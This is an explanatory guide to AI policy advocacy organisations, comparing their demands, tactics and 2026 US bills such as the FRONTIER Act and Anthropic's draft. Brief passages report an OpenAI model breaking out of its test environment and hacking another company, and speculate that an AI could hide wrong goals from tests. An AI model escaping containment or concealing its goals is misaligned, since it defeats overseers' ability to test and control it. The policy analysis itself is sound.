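# Choosing where to work in AI policy advocacy: how organisations differ in positions, tactics and audiences, and how to judge their work

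## What is AI policy advocacy, and which organisations do it?

AI policy advocacy is organised work to change the laws that govern artificial intelligence and the conduct of the companies that build it. Dozens of organisations do this work because their staff and members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Most are small nonprofits, many were founded in 2023 or later, and the best-documented ones work in the United States and Britain. Beyond their concern about catastrophe, they don't agree on much. Some lobby Congress for tighter control of AI chips, while members of one group have chained shut the doors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

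In *AI safety advocacy*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes the job as mostly finding interests that people already share and building coalitions around them, with argument as only one part. An expert it interviewed wanted advocates "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take". Those people are a group's target audience, and may be legislators, voters, judges or AI company staff.

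AI policy advocacy is closely related to policy research, government work and safety work inside AI companies, but the roles differ. With a proposed rule requiring AI developers to let outside auditors check their safety practices, for example, a policy researcher works out what an auditor would need to see for the audit to be meaningful. An advocate gets the rule into a bill and tries to keep it there. A legislator votes on it, and an official enforces it. An engineer on a company's safety team runs the tests that the auditor later inspects. In *Our values and priorities*, the US advocacy group Encode says that industry lobbied an audit provision out of a California bill Encode had sponsored, and that Encode then lobbied to put one into an Illinois law.

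In practice, research and advocacy overlap. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has a separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund is a 501(c)(4), a legal form that allows far more lobbying than an ordinary American charity may do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on technical research and now drafts treaty text. Still, the daily work differs a good deal. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages."

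### The shared concern

The groups care most about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about the few companies that build them. Many also look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

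Encode's priorities cover the main fears about AI. One is misuse, such as somebody using a model to make a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody chose and people can no longer stop them. Encode also worries about concentration of power, in which whoever controls the best AI no longer needs anyone else's consent.

Few groups give these equal weight. ControlAI, which began in Britain, works to prevent extinction from superintelligence and declines to support any policy that does not address that danger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund leads with national security and American leadership in AI. *Our Priorities*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes recommendations on topics ranging from deepfakes and labour-market data to testing whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon.

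Not all AI policy advocacy is opposition to AI. In November 2025, Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The newsletter added a clarification after readers from PauseAI, a protest network, objected to the label "anti-AI". Local campaigns against data centres, which grew sharply in 2025, are largely a separate movement with environmental motives. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make data centre permits easier to get.

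### How groups expect to get what they want

A theory of change is a group's account of the steps by which its activities should lead to the result it wants. PauseAI, for example, wants a global halt to frontier AI development until it can go ahead safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* argues that the pause has to be international because companies and countries are racing one another and none will stop alone.

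PauseAI sees two routes to a pause in AI development. In one, a few governments open treaty negotiations and others join, as happened with blinding laser weapons and with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The other relies on the supply chain for AI chips, in which Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them and ASML supplies the machines TSMC needs. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. Its volunteers protest, write to politicians and meet them. The group expects public awareness to turn into public support, which would then make politicians feel responsible.

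Readers can test each step of a plan like this separately. The last step is probably the weakest here, as PauseAI concedes, because politicians who fully understand the risk might still refuse to slow AI down at home, given the economic and strategic benefits.

ControlAI has a similar goal but starts by briefing lawmakers one at a time, because it sees decision-makers' lack of awareness as the obstacle, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Its staff hope that enough countries will come to see superintelligence as a threat to national security, prohibit it at home, and then agree on inspections and sanctions modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Encode instead pursued its California bill on the theory that states can move faster than Congress and that a first law in the home state of the largest technology companies would make later ones easier to pass.

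These plans reflect a disagreement about the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics treats as acceptable. Encode wanted "a bill that could actually pass", which means working inside the window or near its edge. PauseAI US, a separate American organisation, tries to move the window towards not building AGI while it is dangerous. It deliberately starts with this large demand, and would still see strong regulation as an improvement if the campaign achieved only that.

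Insider tactics influence decisions from within institutions, through briefings, bill drafting and negotiation. Outsider tactics change what is politically possible, through public campaigns, protest and voter organising. These labels describe activities better than organisations, since one organisation can use both. ControlAI holds no demonstrations and has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, but it has also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. PauseAI US scheduled meetings in congressional offices, followed by an afternoon protest outside the Capitol, for one Monday in April 2026 as part of *PauseCon US*.

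Stop AI is at the far outsider end of AI policy advocacy. Its interim leader told KALW, in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), that it is a nonviolent group seeking a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Its founders split from PauseAI over tactics. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Fortune, in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience.

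### From an open letter to an election issue

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 California enacted a milder successor, SB 53, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credited the moratorium's defeat with returning attention to the states. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*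 (2026) described this as the first such call from a prominent American politician.

By then the subject had spread well beyond the advocates. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported the bill alongside calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development. Sanders wanted the issue raised in the midterm campaign and told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, tied their interest to recent cyber incidents and to fears that developers were losing control of their models. Campaigning may not account for all of this change, since events were pushing in the same direction.

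### The organisations

The groups below are a selection. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, and a California State Assembly analysis lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the sponsors of SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), in New York, works through the courts, often with amicus briefs, in which someone outside a case offers arguments to the judges. The Future of Life Institute promotes a global agreement on AI and publishes an index that scores companies' safety practices. The Midas Project is a watchdog that has exposed AI companies' retreats from their safety policies and the methods they use to influence politics. Preemption means a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

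| Organisation | Main demand | Main tactic | Target audience | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | Federal preparation for AGI, including loss-of-control risks | Direct lobbying | Congress and the executive branch | US |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal rules for AI, and no preemption without strong ones | Policy proposals and endorsement of bills | Congress and federal agencies | US |
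| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip security and protection against malicious use | Briefings and meetings that bring lawmakers and industry together | Federal policymakers | US |
| Encode | Transparency and outside audits for frontier developers | Bill sponsorship and coalition building | State legislators and Congress | US |
| Future of Life Institute | International governance of advanced AI | Policy recommendations and company scorecards | Governments, the EU, the UN and AI companies | US, with work in the EU |
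| Secure AI Project | State safety laws for frontier AI | Bill drafting, sponsorship and lobbying | State legislators of both parties | US |
| LASST | Legal accountability for AI developers | Litigation and amicus briefs | Courts and state attorneys general | US |
| ControlAI | A global prohibition on superintelligence | Briefings, backed by messages from constituents | National legislators | UK, also US, Canada and Germany |
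| MIRI | An international agreement that prevents premature superintelligence | Draft treaty text, testimony and public writing | Governments and the general public | US |
| PauseAI | A global halt to frontier development until it is safe | Protests and volunteer lobbying | The public and politicians | International, with a Dutch founder |
| PauseAI US | A pause on frontier development until it is safe | Media work, local groups and grassroots lobbying | Voters and Congress | US |
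| Stop AI | A permanent global ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience | AI companies and the public | US |
| The Midas Project | AI companies that keep their safety commitments | Investigations and publicity | AI companies and the public | US |

These organisations do focus mainly on the United States, but less exclusively than the last column suggests. ControlAI's work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament at which people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified. PauseAI's UK chapter has collected signatures from 63 UK politicians for an open letter and arranged a conference in the European Parliament.

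Descriptions of these groups quickly go out of date. The Center for AI Policy, which drafted and advocated for model legislation, ran out of money and stopped most of its work, keeping only a network for young advocates and a service that reviews bills. Two volunteers, Ben and Severin, described Encode (formerly Encode Justice) as an organisation of high-school and college students in their 2025 list of groups to join. By August 2026, its site listed ten staff, including a general counsel and a director of California policy, and seven of the ten were in Washington.

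There is recent evidence that most of the others are active. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint for federal AI governance in August 2026. LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief defending a California law on the disclosure of training data, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The Secure AI Project and Encode hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Stop AI has recently spent much of its time in court, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted one of its organisers over a blockade at OpenAI's offices in February 2025.

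The AI Policy Network is harder for outsiders to learn about. Its president, Mark Beall, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *Mark Beall*. congress.wiki's summary of lobbying disclosures, *AI Policy Network Inc*, lists $130,000 across four filings and includes "uncontrolled superintelligence" among the subjects raised with Congress.

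### What a recommended list leaves out

Many newcomers will meet the field through 80,000 Hours, whose review recommends the first seven organisations in the table. 80,000 Hours says these organisations "do not all share the same policy positions, tactics, or target audiences" and advises readers to apply to the ones that match their own priorities. It declines to say which policies governments should adopt.

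80,000 Hours does not explain why its list omits ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI. A plausible guess is that the list follows the review's picture of a good advocate as pragmatic and content with incremental progress, which suits a group negotiating amendments in Sacramento better than one demanding a worldwide halt. Small size is a poor explanation, since Encode is listed and has a staff of ten. Having once called for a pause can't be the reason either, since the list includes the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter asking for one. Whatever the reason, choosing these seven organisations took a judgement about which kinds of advocacy deserve a newcomer's time, and readers who treat the list as a complete guide to the field adopt that judgement without realising it.

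Ben and Severin listed ControlAI, Encode, PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and a small group called Collective Action for Existential Safety. Only Encode is also on 80,000 Hours' list. The lists differ partly because Ben and Severin were looking for groups that volunteers could join, while 80,000 Hours was advising people on careers. Their involvement with PauseAI may also have influenced their choices, since they ran sessions for its volunteers and judged it the group best able to absorb new members.

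## What do the organisations ask governments to do?

The groups' demands range from requiring AI developers to publish more about their safety work to banning the most advanced systems. Many groups want staged regulation, meaning binding rules on frontier developers while development continues. Others want governments to halt development, either temporarily or permanently.

Four federal texts from 2026 show these demands in detail, and none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The bill developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees.

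Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had circulated to congressional offices. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They were still taking advice on the bill's wording.

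| Text | Who may block a model | Who certifies auditors | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A new Commerce under secretary licenses those who assess the largest developers | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | In House committees since July |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Nobody: evaluators register and certify themselves | Overrides similar state rules, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Anthropic has promised changes |
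| SAFE AI Act | Emergency authority, with no official named in the announcement | Outside checks, with no certifier named in the announcement | Leaves states free to go further | Outline only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency, which enforces the ban and pause | No outside auditors in the summary: the agency monitors models | Not covered in the summary | Announced in September |

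### Disclosure and whistleblower protection

The mildest demand is that developers tell the public and the government how they handle catastrophic risks. California, New York and Illinois already have such laws, and the June draft closely resembled them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set similar duties nationally. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its disclosure duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those that over three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would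 have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control over a model. Every three months, it would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

The US Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opt in could sue too, but a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

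All this depends on managers reporting honestly, so many groups also want rules against punishing employees who report dangers (whistleblower protection). The June draft included such rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), but the July bill does not. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave state whistleblower laws in place, since they aren't among the subjects on which it overrides state law.

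### Independent audits

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check, but only one tests whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. For the other, every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. It would judge the framework and safety measures themselves, with access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations, require proof of their independence from the AI industry, and revoke the licences of those that did poor work. The bill would shield them from lawsuits over a catastrophe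 unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

A developer meets their benchmark under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A verifier could therefore accept a substantial risk from a model with large enough expected benefits.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the combination of one public standard with competing licensed verifiers. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King approved of the bill for a similar reason, that it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law.

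Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators, but they need only register with the Commerce Department. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had earlier proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop developers shopping for a lenient one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) noted that Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators if the fee doesn't depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for annual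 audits.

Audits also need a capable government office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that was to run the verification system. The July bill gives the job to the new under secretary but has no clause funding the office. In a critique of a separate OpenAI proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that mandatory federal assessments would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. It added that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new private industry.

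Twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate in September to require independent audits.

### Licences and the power to block a model

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy proposed a draft law with permits, monitoring of computer hardware and emergency powers. Mowshowitz discussed the proposal in *RTFB*. The much milder FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register every year, but would not let officials refuse registration on safety grounds.

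A blocking power instead lets developers proceed unless the government stops them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from the model helping someone make a weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

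The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning in an emergency. This order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on these grounds.

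Anthropic's draft uses almost the same threshold of deaths and damage, so the main disagreement is over procedure. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

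Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that some AI accidents may be irreversible, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. It adds that the government had already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, damaging relations with allies. Both concerns are reasonable, and the FRONTIER Act tries to meet them by allowing quick orders that expire unless the Secretary can justify them.

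### Chip export controls

Export controls fall mainly on companies that make and sell advanced chips, which need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell certain chips abroad. The controls require nothing new of American developers. But strict controls could be harsher than any audit rule for a foreign developer that relies on American technology, so export controls are hard to place on a scale of restrictiveness.

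Groups can also support chip export controls for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund pairs chip security with American leadership in AI. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes export controls to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act has no provisions on chip exports.

### A pause, a ban and a treaty

A pause would require developers to stop work on more advanced systems. PauseAI US calls for one, and so do Sanders and Casar, who would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Unlike the global halt that PauseAI wants, the Sanders and Casar pause would apply in one country and could end before anyone knew how to make the systems safe.

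A ban on superintelligence has no planned end, and what it covers depends heavily on how the law defines superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is closer to what most people call AGI than to AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. A law with this definition might apply to products already on sale.

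The new agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. ControlAI and Stop AI also want a ban, but a worldwide one.

A national law can't achieve that, so the Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements. Under a treaty, governments would promise to restrict their own developers and would need a way to catch cheating. ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all want an international agreement.

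Some companies accept part of this argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a unilateral pause by the industry but thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes reports linked in its article *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

### Why preemption divides groups that otherwise agree

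Suppose Congress required developers to have an audit every year, and California wanted one every three months. If the federal law set a floor, or minimum standard, California could still require audits every three months. If it set a ceiling, it would preempt California's rule, and developers would need only the yearly audit.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from going beyond its requirements on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own AI purchases and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. The restriction targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

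Groups that want the same audits and disclosures disagree about whether to accept federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange. Cimino pointed out that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass AI legislation that doesn't also limit regulation by the states. Refusing preemption keeps the state laws, and the option of strengthening them as AI changes, but it could delay national audits or result in no federal law at all.

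Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it over preemption. Fathom applauded the July bill. The online review *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* called the June draft the best-drafted federal AI bill to date.

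The Tech Oversight Project reported that 56% of people in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening local AI laws, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. These numbers are weak evidence of what people think about preemption itself, because Obernolte's constituents were asked about "efforts to weaken California's AI laws", and few people would favour weakening a safety law without being told what they might get in return.

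Three details of the July bill strengthen the critics' case. Its preemption has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years. Preemption also has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and assessments could not begin until the first verifiers were licensed, so some state duties could lapse before federal ones replaced them. Finally, the under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

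The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have taken the critics' side. Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The leak embarrassed Anthropic partly because the company had written in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that preemption "should be surgical". The company also said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict, The Decoder reported.

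The leaked draft overrides the same state frontier laws as the FRONTIER Act and also bars state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin said it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict a frontier model. Hashim, writing in Transformer, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but better on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least set up federal rules that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or safe models.

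Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said new wording would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He still thought common federal standards made sense for disclosure and incident reporting.

Amodei went further in December. On the first of the month, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's latest proposals outside the company. Six days later Amodei answered critics in a long post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) covered in Chinese. The post committed Anthropic to supporting five measures:

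- internal risk assessments
- mandatory tests and audits
- embedded evaluators with access similar to employees'
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI
- slower or blocked releases when a model poses serious safety risks

Amodei also wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards. EconoTimes reported that he had not read the leaked text and that he said staff had gone beyond their task by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption language. In October, however, a company spokesperson had said that the bill "represents the proposals" in Anthropic's framework.

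Amodei says Anthropic's regulatory position has not changed, and he plans to lobby in person at state and federal level. The word "mainly" allows for some preemption. A revised draft, or an endorsement of a bill that preserves state laws, would therefore be better evidence of what the company will accept.

### The Senate letter of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, sets out three minimum demands for any federal AI framework:

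1. The government, and not the companies, must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models and how companies develop them, including models used only inside a company.
3. Federal law must set a strong floor and preserve the states' right to add further rules.

The signatories said whistleblower protection and rules on children's use of chatbots also deserved attention, but left them out of the minimum. They did not ask for licences, chip controls, a pause, a ban or a treaty.

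The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits well and the demand for government standards fairly well, since the under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Neither it nor Anthropic's draft meets the demand on state laws, and Anthropic's draft also gives the government no power to set the standards. The SAFE AI Act outline appears to come closest to meeting the demands, but its sponsors haven't yet published the clauses that would show whether it does.

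Five of the thirteen groups in the earlier table signed: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Many of the other signatories, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, have much broader interests. The AI Policy Network, LASST, ControlAI, MIRI, PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and The Midas Project did not sign.

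A group that did not sign may not have received an invitation, may have missed the deadline, or may avoid joint letters, so its absence does not prove opposition. ControlAI's narrow focus on extinction could explain its absence, but that is a guess. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which wants an international agreement, signed as an individual, so at least one person there was willing to back a much smaller demand.

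### How to find out what a group really supports

A group's slogan is usually vaguer than its position on a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes preemption without strong federal rules, so it could still accept giving up state laws in exchange for strong national ones. The letter it signed in September leaves much less room for that trade. A newcomer would have to ask the group about a particular clause to learn which position it would take in negotiations.

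Endorsements are more informative when the endorser has to give something up. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The endorsement shows that Anthropic was willing to make those practices compulsory, but is little evidence of whether it would accept stricter rules. An advocacy group reveals more when it endorses a bill despite disliking one of its clauses, because it shows which demands it will give up.

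Amendments can reveal more. Obernolte and Trahan invited comments on their June draft, and Fathom thanked them for including improvements "from across the field". The July version no longer had the whistleblower section or the expiry date. The two versions show what changed but not who asked for it, and groups often send such comments privately. A job applicant can ask a group for the comments it submitted, which clauses it tried to change, and whether it would still support the bill if those changes were rejected.

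## Why do people who share the concern want different policies?

Two people can agree that advanced AI might kill everyone and still want very different things from Congress. One may think companies could make their systems safe if a law forced them to try, while the other thinks nobody knows how. They may also disagree about how much time is left, whether China would keep to an agreement, or whether a weak law is better than none.

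### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, reduces these differences to a split between two camps of people who worry about AI. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, for reasons such as competition or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark associates Camp A with voluntary commitments by companies, and Camp B with binding safety standards like those for medicines.

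Tegmark's evidence was a new public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Tegmark offered the new statement to the head of every US frontier company, and none signed. But where people work doesn't always show which camp they are in. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that only fear for their career kept them from signing.

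Many replies objected that this sorts varied views into only two groups. One commenter wanted a global agreement, with safety work in case none came, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. Another proposed a third group for people who doubt that a halt is possible, also doubt that AI can be made safe during a race, and want both efforts funded. Others feared that people would come to treat the labels as identities. One reader reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers) and concluded that most of the movement belonged in Camp A.

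A defender of the split answered that the old, vague alliance hid a choice between two courses of action, one of which would kill everyone. Another reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, treats the two as compatible. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The post argues that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who have more hope for Plan 2 may think extra funding would do more good for Plan 1. The argument depends on this difference in funding, for which the post gives no figures.

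Tegmark's question shows who will publicly back a prohibition, but it is a poor guide to the laws that groups want. Encode and the Secure AI Project want binding rules, which should put them in Camp B, but the Senate letter they signed in September 2026 alongside Tegmark's own institute did not ask for a halt. Six narrower disagreements better explain why groups want different laws.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

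Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race to build it continues. He expects development to move too fast for the people supervising it, who would face new kinds of systems doing work they could not understand. As an early example, he cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

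The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. On this view, an AI could be much cleverer than people and still unable to overcome them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Lee on the "epistemic chasm" between the two sides, who each find the other's intuition baffling.

A person can also take superintelligence fairly seriously and still want little regulation. The policy writer Dean Ball fears that hasty rules would lock in mistakes and doubts that the US government is competent to write good ones. These objections should count for less the more likely an AI takeover is. A clumsy law is worth having if the chance is one in two, but it might do more harm than it prevents if the chance is one in ten thousand.

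Published p(doom) percentages don't settle the matter. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* warns that they differ in what they count as doom, the period they cover and the conditions they assume. A February 2026 survey of the field's leaders found that their estimates also vary.

People also fear different catastrophes. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and a few people taking over a democratic country. Kokotajlo worries most about loss of control, then concentration of power, and thinks most misuse other than biological weapons is manageable. Someone who mainly fears biological weapons might be content with strict tests before each public release. Those tests would do little about a company that keeps its strongest model to itself, and someone who fears concentrated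 power would also want to know who controls the agency that can halt a model.

### How soon could it happen?

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The evidence includes AI companies' revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can finish alone, which has grown exponentially for years. If OpenAI's revenue keeps tripling each year, by the early 2030s it will reach the level Kokotajlo expects from AGI. Kokotajlo also says that people have repeatedly claimed some barrier would stop progress, and that AI has overcome each one within a couple of years.

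*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) argues that superintelligence could be several decades away, because so much is unknown, and that even pessimistic forecasters allow for much later dates. It therefore supports putting some resources into a mass movement, even though it might take years to become useful.

Someone who expects AI research to be automated in 2028 may think the Congress that takes office in January 2027 is the last one able to act in time. A law that needs two years to license its first auditors would then be nearly worthless. If legislators had twenty years, they could pass a weak law, see where it fails and amend it. But short timelines also leave less time to win large demands, so they don't automatically favour the largest one. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, tells people who don't expect it soon that they should oppose a slowdown and say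 so plainly.

### How hard is AI to make safe?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks researchers who rely on AI to help solve alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nothing like today's methods can safely produce superintelligence, and he doubts people would listen to it.

Kokotajlo is more hopeful, but only if there is enough time. A capable AI might realise it has the wrong goals and hide this until it no longer needed to, so tests could miss the most dangerous failures. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone would solve the problem in ten years, but thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people.

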